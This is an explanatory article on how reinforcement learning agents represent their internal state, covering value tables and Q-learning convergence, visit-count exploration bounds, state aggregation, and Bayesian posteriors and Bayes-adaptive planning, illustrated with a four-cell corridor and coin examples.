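# Internal state representations in reinforcement learning agents: value tables, parameter distributions and network weights

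## What is the internal state of a reinforcement learning agent?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. The agent's internal state is all the data it keeps from one action to the next. A program that plays arcade games might keep the last few screen images, the weights of a neural network and a store of past moves and scores. Earlier events can affect the next action only through that data, so what the designer chooses to store, and in what form, limits what the agent can learn.

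### Basic terms and a four-cell corridor

An agent and its environment (everything outside the agent) interact in steps. At each step the agent sends out an action, and the environment returns an observation, such as a camera image, together with a number, the reward. Designers usually define the agent's goal as a large return, which is a discounted sum of rewards:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the sum of discounted rewards stays finite even if the interaction never ends. A value below 1 also makes early rewards count for more than late ones. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, calculates that with γ = 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17.

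A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The value function gives the expected return from each state under a given policy. The action value, or Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and then following the policy. According to the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), reward measures immediate performance and value measures long-run performance.

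For example, an agent might move along a row of four cells, numbered 1 to 4 from left to right, with an exit at each end. It can step left or right from any cell. Stepping right out of cell 4 ends the episode with a reward of 1, stepping left out of cell 1 ends it with a reward of 0, and all other steps give no reward. The discount factor is 0.9.

The best possible action values in this corridor follow from the Bellman equation, which ties the value of each action to the values available one step later:

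Q(s, a) = E[r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and E is the average over random outcomes. The calculation starts at the right-hand exit and works backwards. Stepping right from cell 4 is worth 1. Stepping right from cell 3 earns no immediate reward but leads to a cell worth 1, so the step is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. Stepping left from cell 4 leads to cell 3, so that step is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

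| Cell | Step left | Step right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.729 |
| 2 | 0.656 | 0.81 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 1 |

Stepping right is best in every cell, but this result depends on the discount factor. With γ = 1, every entry except the left exit would equal 1, because the agent could always go back and collect the reward later. The table would then give no reason to prefer either direction in cells 2, 3 and 4. With γ = 0, only the last step out of cell 4 would have a nonzero value.

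An agent that doesn't know these numbers at the start must estimate them from experience, which sometimes requires trying actions that look inferior. The simplest method is epsilon-greedy exploration: with probability ε the agent picks an action at random, and otherwise it picks the action with the highest estimated value. With two actions and ε = 0.1, the agent picks the favoured action with probability 0.95, because half of the random picks also land on it. This rule is crude because it doesn't account for the size of the gap between the estimates. In Murphy's example, the probability is 0.95 whether the estimates are 9 and 1 or 5.1 and 4.9. The rule also doesn't account for how much data each estimate is based on, which is one reason a single best guess is often not enough.

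### Why the state has to be bounded

In the corridor, the cell number is all an agent needs to know about its position. In most environments, a single observation provides less information than the agent needs, so it has to use its history, the full sequence of its actions and observations. The number of possible histories grows quickly with each step. With two actions and four possible observations, there are already 8¹⁰, or about a billion, different histories of ten steps.

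Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2023), in *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents*, start from the fact that agents run on computers with finite capacity. A real agent therefore has to keep a finite summary of its history and choose its actions from that summary. They call the summary the agent state, and they count everything about the agent as part of it: parameters, memory, weights, even the update rules. Lu, Van Roy and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit*, write the way it changes as

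Xₜ₊₁ = f(Xₜ, Aₜ, Oₜ₊₁, Uₜ₊₁)

The new agent state Xₜ₊₁ depends on the old agent state Xₜ, the latest action Aₜ, the observation Oₜ₊₁ that followed it, and a random draw Uₜ₊₁ made by the agent, for instance to choose which stored experiences to train on. The update rule does not take the full history as an input, so memory and computation per step need not grow over time.

Abel and colleagues leave the random draw out of their definition and require a finite set of possible agent states. They argue that this definition covers every agent built so far, except those that use random bits. Their examples are the deep Q-network (DQN), which learned to play arcade games from screen images, and MuZero, which plays chess, Go and arcade games using a model it learns itself.

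Some summaries are easy to compute from the whole history but impossible to update step by step from their previous value alone. Take a single bit that records whether the agent has gone left exactly as often as right. If the old bit is "no" and the agent steps left, the new bit could be either "yes" or "no". To determine which, the agent would have to store the running difference between left and right steps, and that number can grow without limit.

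### The agent's state is not the environment's state

Much of the textbook theory uses the same symbol for the observation, the environment's state and the agent's own state. As Murphy notes, this works in a Markov decision process, the standard model of the field, because the observation reveals the environment's state completely and the next state depends only on the present state and action. In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the three can differ because the observation may not fully reveal the environment's state. For example, a robot in a building may receive an image that could show any of a dozen doors, each requiring a different action.

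Sutton (2022), in *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker*, uses the term "subjective state" for the agent's side of this split. This state summarises the interaction so far in a form that helps select actions and predict rewards, and it need not match the world's inner workings.

A large mismatch between an agent's internal state and its environment can still do little harm. *Simple Agent, Complex Environment* (Dong, Van Roy and Zhou, 2021) simulates a service station with room for one customer. Each customer pays $1 on arrival. A fast mode of service costs $0.50 per time step and always finishes within one step, while a slow mode is free and finishes in any given step with probability one half. The agent's state was a single bit recording whether a customer was present. The environment was more complex because the arrival rate depended on the longest service time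 among the last dozen customers, as if slow service hurt the station's reputation. The best policy is to serve fast at every step, which earns $0.50 per step on average. An agent that learned action values for its one-bit state did better than always serving slowly. Two simpler baseline agents, one that assumed the arrival rate would stay the same and one that tested only small changes, never left the slow mode. The learning agent did not represent reputation, but its estimates of long-run reward captured enough of reputation's effect to produce the improvement.

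### Algorithmic, situational and epistemic state

"Everything the agent keeps" is a broad category, and Lu and colleagues split it into three parts:

- The **situational state** summarises where the agent is now.
- The **epistemic state** holds what the agent has learned about its environment.
- The **algorithmic state** holds data that the agent needs for its own later computations and that carries no information about the environment or past observations.

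The state of a simplified DQN agent can be divided into situational, epistemic and algorithmic parts. The agent feeds its last M observations into a neural network that estimates the value of each possible action, and it acts epsilon-greedily on those estimates. The last M observations are its situational state. Sutton mentions that in arcade games this may be the last four video frames and the most recent action. The epistemic state consists of the network's weights and the replay buffer, which stores the N most recent inputs, actions and rewards, where N is far larger than M. The agent keeps retraining the network from this buffer. The plain version needs no algorithmic state, since it can discard each random number after using it to explore.

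The replay buffer shows that the division depends on how data is used rather than on its format. The latest screen images are both in the buffer and among the last M observations. The network uses the last M observations as input about the current state of the game, and the images in the buffer are used to train it.

An agent needs algorithmic state when it has to stick to a random choice. Lu and colleagues describe a version of DQN that uses an ensemble of K networks instead of one. Every τ steps, the agent draws one network at random and follows its estimates until the next draw. The index of the chosen network is algorithmic state because it affects every action but carries no information about the game.

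The scheme also covers agents without neural networks. Dong and colleagues tested one such agent on the service station. Its epistemic state consists of a table of action values and a table of how often the agent has tried each action in each state, and its algorithmic state is a clock.

Terminology varies across the literature. Dong and colleagues call the situational part the "aleatoric state". *Agent-state based policies in POMDPs* (Sinha and Mahajan, 2024) uses "agent state" for roughly the situational part alone. Murphy treats the policy's parameters as a separate process that changes more slowly than the internal state.

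### Two kinds of uncertainty

The three parts of the agent state correspond to three sources of uncertainty. Algorithmic uncertainty matters far less for learning than the other two, because it comes from the agent's own random draws.

Epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the environment, and more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in outcomes that remains even when the environment is fully known. Lu and colleagues illustrate the difference with an agent that can connect to any arcade game. Before play begins, the agent's designer doesn't know which game it will face or how that game behaves, and this uncertainty is epistemic. If the game turns out to be Tetris, the shape of the next falling piece stays random however long the agent plays, and this uncertainty is aleatoric.

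Information theory lets us measure epistemic uncertainty in bits, as the entropy of the environment given the history. Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have heads on both sides, so the epistemic uncertainty is one bit. If a toss lands tails, no epistemic uncertainty remains, while if it lands heads, the probability that the coin is two-headed rises to 2/3 and about 0.92 bits remain. Heads has probability 3/4, so on average about 0.69 bits remain after one toss, and the agent gains about 0.31 bits of information. If the coin turns out to be fair, each later toss still has one bit of aleatoric uncertainty, which further tossing cannot reduce.

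An agent that confuses the two will explore badly, because it may keep sampling something that is merely noisy or give up on something it has hardly tried.

### When a summary of history loses nothing

A bounded situational state discards information, sometimes without making the agent perform worse. Sinha and Mahajan give two conditions for a summary of the history to be an information state: together with the chosen action, it must predict both the expected reward and its own next value as well as the full history would. They show that an agent that acts on an information state can do as well as one that remembers the full history, and that the Bellman equation holds with the information state in place of the environment's state.

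The classic example of an internal state is the belief state, a probability distribution over the possible states of the environment given the history so far. It always keeps all the information in the history that is relevant to predicting future observations and rewards. However, updating it takes a lot of computation and requires a correct model of the environment, which a learning agent does not have at the start. The popular alternative, a window of recent observations and actions, takes little computation and needs no model, but it can leave out relevant information from earlier in the history.

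In the corridor, for example, the cell number is an information state if the agent can read it. Now suppose the agent learns its starting cell, but after that all cells look alike. A window that covers only the last two moves may contain "right, right". An agent that started in cell 1 is then in cell 3, where another step right earns nothing, while an agent that started in cell 2 is in cell 4, where the same step earns 1. The agent cannot predict the reward from the window, so the first condition fails. A running record of the current cell would satisfy both conditions, and it needs only two bits.

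An agent whose internal state fails these conditions can still act optimally. In this corridor, for example, an agent with no memory is optimal if it always steps right. The conditions guarantee that nothing is lost, but a smaller summary may be enough for acting well. When the conditions fail and performance does suffer, a fixed deterministic rule may not be the best policy. Sinha and Mahajan give examples in which an agent with an imperfect summary does better by randomising its actions or by changing its rule over time.

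### What the agent stores and how it encodes it

Designing an agent's epistemic state means deciding what the stored knowledge is about and in what form the agent holds it. Murphy lists these as separate questions, but phrases such as "a Q-table agent" or "a neural agent" tend to conflate them. An agent can learn a value function, a policy, a model of the environment or some mixture, and it can represent any of these with a table or with a function that has adjustable parameters, such as a neural network.

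An agent cannot keep everything, so its designer must choose what information it retains. Lu and colleagues use "environment proxy" for what the epistemic state retains information about. For DQN, the proxy is an action value function. The screen images contain much more information about the game, most of which the agent discards once the images leave the replay buffer. Other designers choose a policy or a simplified model as the proxy. Sutton's account of a complete agent includes a policy, a value function and a transition model (a component that predicts the next state for each action), though he adds that few agents have all of his components fully developed. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* also treats the model as optional.

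In the corridor, every kind of content can take every kind of encoding:

| Content | Table | Probability distribution | Network weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | The probability of stepping right, for each of 4 cells | The probability that each of the 16 deterministic policies is the best one | A network that turns a cell number into a probability of stepping right |
| Action values | 8 numbers, one per cell and direction | A mean and a variance for each of the 8 numbers | A network that turns a cell number into two action values |
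| Model | The next cell and the reward, for each of 8 cases | A distribution over what each exit pays | A network that predicts the next cell and the reward |

The columns can also overlap. Murphy's example of a table that holds a distribution is the Bernoulli bandit, a row of slot machines that each pay 1 or 0 with an unknown probability. For each machine, the agent keeps two numbers, α and β, which define a beta distribution over that probability. A win adds 1 to α and a loss adds 1 to β. Starting from α = β = 1, which treats all probabilities as equally likely, three wins and one loss give α = 4 and β = 2, with a mean of 4/6, or about 0.67. These two table entries encode the machine's complete posterior, the probability distribution over the unknown quantity given the data. The visit counts that Dong and colleagues keep beside their action values give part of this information. They record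 how much experience each estimate is based on, but do not define a distribution.

Weights can also encode a distribution. If the expected reward is a weighted sum of known features and the noise is Gaussian with known variance, Bayes' rule gives the exact posterior over the weights. The calculation is much harder for a neural network, so designers use approximations such as the ensemble version of DQN. It trains each of its K networks on the same data with different random perturbations, and the K sets of weights together represent a range of plausible action value functions. When the networks give similar values for an action, the data have largely determined its value. Disagreement gives the agent a reason to try the action and learn more about it.

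## What can an agent learn with a table of action values?

The simplest way to store action values is a table with one number for every pair of state and action. The standard method for filling in such a table is Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in a Cambridge PhD thesis, *Learning from Delayed Rewards* (1989). After each step the agent changes a single entry, the one for the state it was in and the action it took:

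Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The target is r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), which is the right-hand side of the Bellman equation with the observed reward and next state in place of the average over all possible outcomes. If the step ends the episode, the target is just r. The step size α, between 0 and 1, sets how far the entry moves toward the target. At 0 the agent learns nothing, and at 1 the target replaces the old entry.

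The target contains another entry of the same table, so the agent updates one estimate towards a target that depends on another. This is called bootstrapping. It lets the agent learn from every step without waiting for the episode to end, and without a model of the environment. However, an error in one entry spreads to the entries for earlier states.

Because the target uses the maximum over next actions, the agent learns about the next action with the highest estimated value even when it takes a different one. Singh et al. call algorithms that learn from such hypothetical actions off-policy, and point out that they can separate exploration from control. If the corridor agent steps right into cell 4 and then moves left at random, the move left does not lower its estimate for the step into cell 4.

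### Three episodes in the corridor

Suppose the corridor agent starts with a table of zeros, begins every episode in cell 1, always steps right, and uses α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9. In the first episode, the first three steps earn nothing and lead to cells whose entries are all 0, so they change nothing. The last step earns 1 and moves the entry for cell 4 halfway there, to 0.5. In the second episode, the step from cell 3 leads to a cell worth 0.5, so its entry rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.225. The entries for "right" develop as follows:

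| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After episode 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| After episode 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After episode 3 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| After episode 10 | 0.604 | 0.766 | 0.890 | 0.999 |
| True value | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

Information about the reward moves back one cell per episode. After three successful episodes, the entry for cell 1 is still 0, and in a corridor of 100 cells it would not change until the hundredth episode.

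Much of this delay comes from the order of the updates. If the agent waited until the end of the first episode and then made the same four updates in reverse, all four entries would be above zero after that one episode, and the entry for cell 1 would be 0.046. An agent that remembers its steps can also use each of them more than once. Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, warn that this reuse biases learning towards the sample of outcomes the agent happened to see. With endless reuse, the agent would compute the best actions for that sample instead of for the real environment.

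### When the table converges

Watkins and Dayan proved that, under certain conditions, every entry of the table converges to the optimal action value with probability 1. Their proof uses an imaginary card game. Each step the agent has taken is recorded on a card, with the newest card on top of the deck. To play an action in some state, the player searches down the deck for a card with that state and action, then flips a coin that lands heads with probability α, that step's step size. On heads, the player collects the reward on the card and moves to the next state written there, keeping only the older cards. On tails, the search continues. The bottom card holds the table's initial values, which the player collects on reaching it. The table's current values equal the best achievable values in this game, and as the deck grows, the game's rewards and transition probabilities approach those of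 the real environment.

The most demanding condition is that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often. The agent that always steps right violates it, so its four entries for "left" stay at 0. A greedy agent that starts from zeros and breaks ties by going left never changes any entry, because it leaves through the left exit on the first step of every episode and earns nothing. The condition also excludes environments in which a mistake is permanent, such as one where a robot can destroy itself, because the agent cannot try again. Watkins and Dayan concede that the condition is strong, but say that no method could guarantee an optimal policy under a weaker one.

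For each entry, the step sizes must add up to infinity, while their squares must have a finite sum. A step size of 1/(t + 1) at the t-th visit satisfies both conditions. A step size of 1/(t + 1)² shrinks too fast, and the arbitrary initial value keeps half of its weight forever. A constant step size breaks the condition on the squares. That did no harm in the corridor, where nothing is random. But if the right exit gives a reward of 1 only half the time and 0 otherwise, the true value of the last step is 0.5. With α = 0.5, every reward of 1 moves the entry to 0.5 or above and every reward of 0 moves it to 0.5 or below, so it never settles. Designers often accept this because shrinking steps make an agent adapt more and more slowly to changes in its environment.

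The theorem also assumes a finite Markov decision process with bounded rewards. This rules out the version of the corridor in which all cells look alike, and environments whose rules change during learning, for example because other agents are also learning. The discount factor γ must be below 1. Watkins and Dayan sketch an extension to γ = 1 for environments where every episode must end whatever the agent does, but this excludes the corridor, where an agent can move back and forth between two cells forever.

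The proof that Q-learning converges assumes that action values are stored in a table. According to Watkins and Dayan, Watkins's 1989 thesis shows that Q-learning may not converge correctly with other representations.

### What a table can and cannot express

A table can represent any value function over its states, however irregular, because each entry can change without affecting its neighbours. For the same reason, an experience in one state teaches the agent nothing about a similar state, except through bootstrapping along paths that connect them. If the agent never tries an action in a given state, the entry for that pair keeps its initial value.

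The table doesn't record which entries these are. After three episodes in the corridor, both entries for cell 1 are 0, although the agent has stepped right from there three times and has never stepped left. The true values are 0.729 for right and 0 for left. A reader can't tell from the entries which action the agent has tried or which is worth more. Even the entry for an action the agent has tried many times is a point estimate, a single best guess with no measure of confidence.

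A table of action values takes much less memory than a stored model of the environment. According to *Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Discounted MDPs with Short Burn-In Time* (2023), the table's memory grows with the number of states S times the number of actions A, while an estimate of all transition probabilities takes memory on the order of S²A. With 1,000 states and 4 actions, the table holds 4,000 numbers and the model about 4 million.

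The number of states, S, grows exponentially with the number of features used to describe a state. Thirty yes-or-no features give 2³⁰, or about 1.07 billion, states. With two actions and four bytes per entry, the table takes up about 8.6 gigabytes, which a computer can still hold. With 60 features, an agent taking a million steps per second would need about 73,000 years to visit every entry once.

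### Visit counts and optimistic exploration

The convergence theorem puts no limit on how long learning takes, and with epsilon-greedy exploration it can take extremely long. In the standard example, a combination lock, one action is correct at each step in the first half of an episode, and a single mistake sends the agent to states without reward for the rest of the episode. If the table starts at zero, it stays at zero until the agent gets the whole combination right by luck. With A actions and episodes of H steps, the probability of this is at most 1/A^(H/2) per episode. For 4 actions and 40 steps, that is about one in a trillion.

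Jin, Bubeck and colleagues (2018), in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?*, showed that a count beside each entry is enough to avoid this. They consider episodes of fixed length H with rewards between 0 and 1 and no discounting, and the agent keeps a separate table for each step of the episode. Every entry starts at H, the highest return possible, and the agent always takes the action with the highest entry. At the t-th visit to an entry, it adds a bonus to the target:

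bₜ = c · √(H³ι / t)

where c is a constant and ι is a logarithmic factor. At the hundredth visit the bonus is a tenth of what it was at the first. With high probability, every entry stays at or above the true optimal value, so an action that looks best either is good or has had too few tries. In the second case, trying it brings its entry down, and the agent turns to something else. It needs no random exploration.

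Jin and colleagues measure learning by regret, the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy. They prove that with high probability this agent's regret over T steps is at most on the order of √(H⁴SAT), ignoring logarithmic factors. Since the bound grows with the square root of T, the bound on average regret per step halves each time the number of steps quadruples. A second version of the bonus accounts for how much the value of the next state has varied, which improves the leading term to √(H³SAT). They also show that no algorithm can guarantee better than the order of √(H²SAT).

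Their step size, (H + 1)/(H + t), is essential. With H = 10, it is 0.1 at the hundredth visit, whereas 1/t would give 0.01. Early targets contain poor estimates of later states, and a step size of 1/t gives them the same weight as recent targets. With the larger step size, roughly the latest 1/H of the visits determine the entry. Both step sizes meet the convergence theorem's conditions on the two sums, but learning with 1/t can take time exponential in H.

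Later work closed the remaining gap to the lower bound. The UCB-Advantage algorithm (2020) reached √(H²SAT), but its guarantee only holds once T exceeds the order of S⁶A⁴H²⁸. For a toy problem with 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps per episode, this is about 6 × 10²⁶ steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. *Breaking the Sample Complexity Barrier to Regret-Optimal Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2021) lowered the threshold to SAH¹⁰, or about 200 million steps in the same example. Its agent may change its policy after every episode, which is a problem where each change takes a lot of time or money. Zhang, Zheng and Xue (2025), in *Regret-Optimal Q-Learning with Low Cost for Single-Agent and Federated Reinforcement Learning*, kept the low threshold and reduced the number of policy changes to grow only logarithmically with T.

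These are worst-case results, and learning is easier when the best action is clearly better than the others. *Variance-Aware Fine-Grained Gap-Dependent Bounds for Online Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xue and Zheng, 2026) bounds the regret of a refined version of Jin and colleagues' second algorithm in terms of the gaps in value between the best action and the others. For a fixed environment with clear gaps, the bound grows with powers of log T instead of √T. Earlier bounds of this type grew in proportion to 1/Δ, where Δ is the smallest gap. If the environment is deterministic, the new bound grows only with the cube root of 1/Δ, so a gap of 0.001 contributes a factor of 10 instead of 1,000.

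The number of steps needed still grows with the size of the table. By the lower bound, an agent needs on the order of H⁴SA/ε² steps in the worst case to get its average loss per episode down to ε. With 30 yes-or-no features, two actions, ten steps per episode and ε = 1, that is about 2 × 10¹³ steps. To learn faster, an agent has to use one experience to learn about several states.

### Merging states

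The simplest way to do that is state aggregation, which merges entries so that several state-action pairs share one number. In the corridor, stepping right from cell 1 and left from cell 3 are both worth 0.729, because both lead to cell 2. Stepping right from cell 2 and left from cell 4 are both worth 0.81. Six numbers could therefore replace the eight without error, though a designer would have to know in advance which pairs match.

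Merging cells 3 and 4 is a more realistic choice, since a designer might guess that neighbouring cells are similar. The first reward at the exit then raises the estimate for both cells. But their true values for "right" are 0.9 and 1, and the shared entry cannot equal both. If the agent always steps right and its step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, the shared entry q converges to the average of its two targets, q = (0.9q + 1)/2, which gives about 0.909. The error is harmless here because "right" still beats "left" in both cells.

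Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2019), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Aggregated States*, worked out what merging costs in general. Their agent is essentially the optimistic one of Jin and colleagues with M merged entries per step instead of SA separate ones. Let ε be the largest difference between the optimal values of any two pairs that share an entry. Over K episodes, the regret is at most of the order

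√(H⁵MK) + εHK

The number of states and actions does not appear in either term. The first term is the loss from learning, and it now depends on M. The second is the loss from merging, which further experience doesn't remove, so the agent may go on losing up to 6ε per step.

Many common algorithms can have a larger permanent loss, proportional to εH per step in the worst case. With ε = 0.01 and H = 100, that could be the entire reward. Surprisingly, these include methods that sample past episodes uniformly from a replay buffer. The agent of Dong, Van Roy and Zhou instead updates only from its latest episode.

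### A table over the agent's own states

Merging states of the environment still works only if the environment has a manageable description and the agent can observe its state. In *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, Dong and colleagues drop both assumptions and the division into episodes. Their agent, the one that ran the service station, keeps values and counts for each situational state. It therefore merges whole histories, because any two that lead to the same situational state share their entries.

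The agent uses a discount factor of 1 − 1/τ, which corresponds to planning about τ steps ahead, and raises τ over time. Its regret after T steps, compared with a given policy, is at most of the order

(√(SA) + τ_π) · T^(4/5) + Δ · T

plus terms that matter less as T grows. S is now the number of situational states, which the designer chooses. The averaging time τ_π measures how long it takes for the policy's average reward to become apparent. The distortion Δ is the largest difference in optimal value, for the same action, between two histories that the agent treats as the same, over all planning horizons of at least τ_π. The bound contains nothing about the size of the environment, which could be as complex as the World Wide Web.

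If the distortion Δ is zero, the average loss per step shrinks towards zero. Otherwise, an error remains, but in the long run the agent loses at most 3Δ per step compared with the best policy that depends only on its situational state, and at most 4Δ compared with the best policy of any kind.

Some loss of this sort is unavoidable. Dong and colleagues give the example of an environment that gives a reward of 1 whenever the agent's action differs from its previous one. An agent with two actions and only one situational state cannot remember what it did last. Alternating would earn 1 per step, while flipping a coin earns 0.5, so the unavoidable loss is 0.5, half the distortion of 1. Dong and colleagues conclude that the loss equals the distortion because they overlook random policies and consider only always taking the same action, which earns 0.

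The guarantee is also very loose. With the service station's two situational states and two actions, and rewards between 0 and 1, the first term of the full bound exceeds T until T is above 10¹⁶. Until then, the bound is weaker than the trivial limit of losing at most 1 per step. The planning horizon grows only as the fifth root of time, so the agent needs 100,000 steps to plan 10 steps ahead and 10 billion to plan 100 steps ahead. In the version covered by the proof, the agent also discards its experience each time the horizon grows. When Dong and colleagues ran this version on the service station, the agent took a very long time to improve. The better results came from a variant that raised the horizon smoothly, kept its counts and used a bonus about one ninth as large.

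## What does a probability distribution over parameters add?

Suppose an agent is estimating the probability that a coin lands heads. If it starts from Beta(1, 1), which treats all probabilities as equally likely, its estimate is 0.5. After 49 heads and 49 tails, its distribution is Beta(50, 50), and its estimate is still 0.5. If the next flip is heads, Beta(1, 1) becomes Beta(2, 1), with a mean of 0.667, while Beta(50, 50) becomes Beta(51, 50), with a mean of 0.505. An agent that stored only the number 0.5 could not determine which of these updates to make.

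Lu and colleagues use an example with coins to argue that a point estimate holds too little information for efficient learning. It doesn't show how much evidence supports it, and both the right size for the next update and the benefit of collecting more data depend on that. An agent can still learn from point estimates with a preset step size and random exploration, but it typically gives up more reward than necessary for each bit of information it gains. Visit counts recover some of the missing information, but they don't record how one estimate depends on another.

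*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the effect on exploration with three slot machines. Machine A has paid out in 600 of 1,000 plays, B in 400 of 1,000, and C in 2 of 5. Starting from uniform priors, their estimated payout probabilities are 0.60, 0.40 and 0.43. A greedy agent keeps playing A and will probably never try C again. An epsilon-greedy agent divides its random plays equally among the machines, although B has practically no chance of being the best. C has an 18% chance of being the best under the posterior, so it is the one worth testing.

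### Updating a posterior

After every toss, the coin's posterior is another beta distribution. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey of the field, describes several such conjugate families, in which the posterior has the same form as the prior.

For an unknown transition with more than two possible outcomes, the usual posterior is a Dirichlet distribution. The agent keeps one count for each possible next state and adds 1 to the matching count after each step. Suppose the corridor floor is slippery, so an attempt to step right from cell 2 can end in cell 1, 2 or 3. The agent starts with a count of 1 for each, then makes ten attempts, which end once in cell 1, twice in cell 2 and seven times in cell 3. Its counts are now 2, 3 and 8, and it estimates the probability of reaching cell 3 as 8/13, or about 0.62. Separate counts for every state and action require S²A numbers, as many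 as a table of transition probabilities. An agent can also keep a posterior over the reward function, and some researchers hope that uncertainty about the reward will make agents defer to people.

Separate counts don't carry over from one cell to another. A Gaussian posterior over shared weights does. Suppose the expected reward of an action is θ·a, where a is a list of d known features and θ a list of d unknown weights. The agent stores a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ for the weights. After an action with features a and reward r, the Kalman update gives

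Σ′ = (Σ⁻¹ + aaᵀ/σ²)⁻¹

μ′ = Σ′(Σ⁻¹μ + ar/σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the Gaussian noise in the rewards.

Suppose two weights each have a prior mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and σ² = 1. An action with features (1, 1) earns a reward of 3. Both means rise to 1, both variances fall to 2/3, and the covariance becomes −1/3, because the agent has learned more about the sum of the weights than about either one. An action with features (1, 0) then earns a reward of 2. The mean of the first weight rises to 1.4. The mean of the second falls to 0.8, although this action didn't involve it, because a larger first weight accounts for more of the earlier reward and leaves less for the second.

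The covariance matrix makes this inference possible, but it has d² entries for d weights. With 1,000 weights, that is a million numbers. With a million weights, it is a trillion, or about 4 terabytes at four bytes each. The computation per step also grows with d². Lu and colleagues mention updates that need only about d numbers but retain less information.

### Unknown parameters and unknown positions

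A posterior over parameters is easy to confuse with a belief state, the distribution over the environment's current hidden state. After action a and observation o, an agent updates its belief b by

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1.

For example, suppose the agent starts in a random cell of the original corridor, where the floor isn't slippery and all the cells look the same. It assigns each of the four cells probability 1/4. It steps right and the episode continues, so it wasn't in cell 4 and is now in cell 2, 3 or 4, with probability 1/3 each. After another step right that doesn't end the episode, only cells 3 and 4 remain, with probability 1/2 each. The agent has narrowed down its location without learning anything about how the corridor works.

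The agent's belief about its position is part of the situational state, while the Dirichlet counts for the slippery floor are part of the epistemic state. When a new episode starts in a random cell, the agent has to reset its belief about its position but can keep what it has learned about the floor. An agent that knows neither its position nor how slippery the floor is needs a joint distribution over both, because its estimate of how far it has moved depends on how slippery it thinks the floor is.

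### Planning with the posterior as part of the state

Although the two kinds of distribution have different roles, an agent can plan with them in the same way. The Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process treats the agent's posterior as part of the state. Arumugam and Singh, in *Planning to the Information Horizon of BAMDPs via Epistemic State Abstraction*, define it for a finite set of candidate environments θ. Each hyperstate consists of the physical state s and the posterior p over the candidates. For an agent with a limited number of steps left, the Bellman equation becomes

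V(s, p) = maxₐ [R(s, a) + Σ_θ p(θ) Σₛ′ P_θ(s′ | s, a) V(s′, p′)]

where p′ is the posterior after the agent has seen the transition from s to s′, and V(s′, p′) is the value with one step fewer to go. An action can therefore be valuable because of the reward it brings, the physical state it leads to, or what the agent learns from it. A policy that solves this equation is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other policy earns more on average over the prior.

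An agent that plans for how its distribution will change explores without bonuses or random actions. Suppose a safe machine pays 0.55 on every play, and a coin pays 1 for heads and 0 for tails, with a Beta(1, 1) prior on its probability of heads. With one play left, the safe machine is better, since the coin's expected payoff is 0.5. With two plays left, playing safe twice earns 1.10. If the agent tosses the coin first, it expects 0.5 from that toss. After heads it tosses again, for an expected 0.667, and after tails it switches to the safe machine. The expected total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.667 + 0.5 × 0.55, or 1.108, so the agent should start with the coin even though its expected payoff on the first play is lower.

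The Bayes-optimal policy usually earns less reward than a policy designed with full knowledge of the environment. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a racing driver on an unfamiliar track, who first drives and brakes a few times to find out how slippery it is, which makes the first lap slower.

Planning is difficult because there are so many hyperstates. Two coins tossed 100 times in all can produce 176,851 sets of counts for heads and tails. A planner that works backwards from the last toss also needs the counts for all shorter sequences, which brings the total to about 4.6 million. With ten coins, sequences of exactly 100 tosses can produce about 5 × 10²¹ sets of counts. If the coins are independent and rewards are discounted, the planner can instead calculate a score for each coin separately, called the Gittins index, and it's optimal to toss the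 coin with the highest score. This shortcut fails when one action gives information about another, and in most environments where actions change the physical state.

### Merging similar posteriors

Arumugam and Singh shrink the problem by merging hyperstates, much as state aggregation merges table entries. Their method, epistemic state abstraction, picks a finite set of representative posteriors such that every possible posterior lies within distance δ of one of them. The distance is total variation, the largest difference in probability that two distributions assign to any event. For each candidate environment, the set must include the posterior that assigns that environment probability 1. The planner replaces each posterior with a nearby representative.

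Rounding to certainty can also shorten the part of the plan that deals with learning. If the earlier coin, which is either fair or two-headed, lands heads ten times in a row, the probability that it is two-headed is 1,024/1,025, and further heads will never make it exactly 1. With δ = 0.001, the planner rounds this posterior to certainty and from then on only has to solve the problem for a two-headed coin. Arumugam and Singh define the information horizon as the number of steps until all uncertainty is gone, whatever the agent does. If δ is too large, the agent becomes certain too early and may be wrong.

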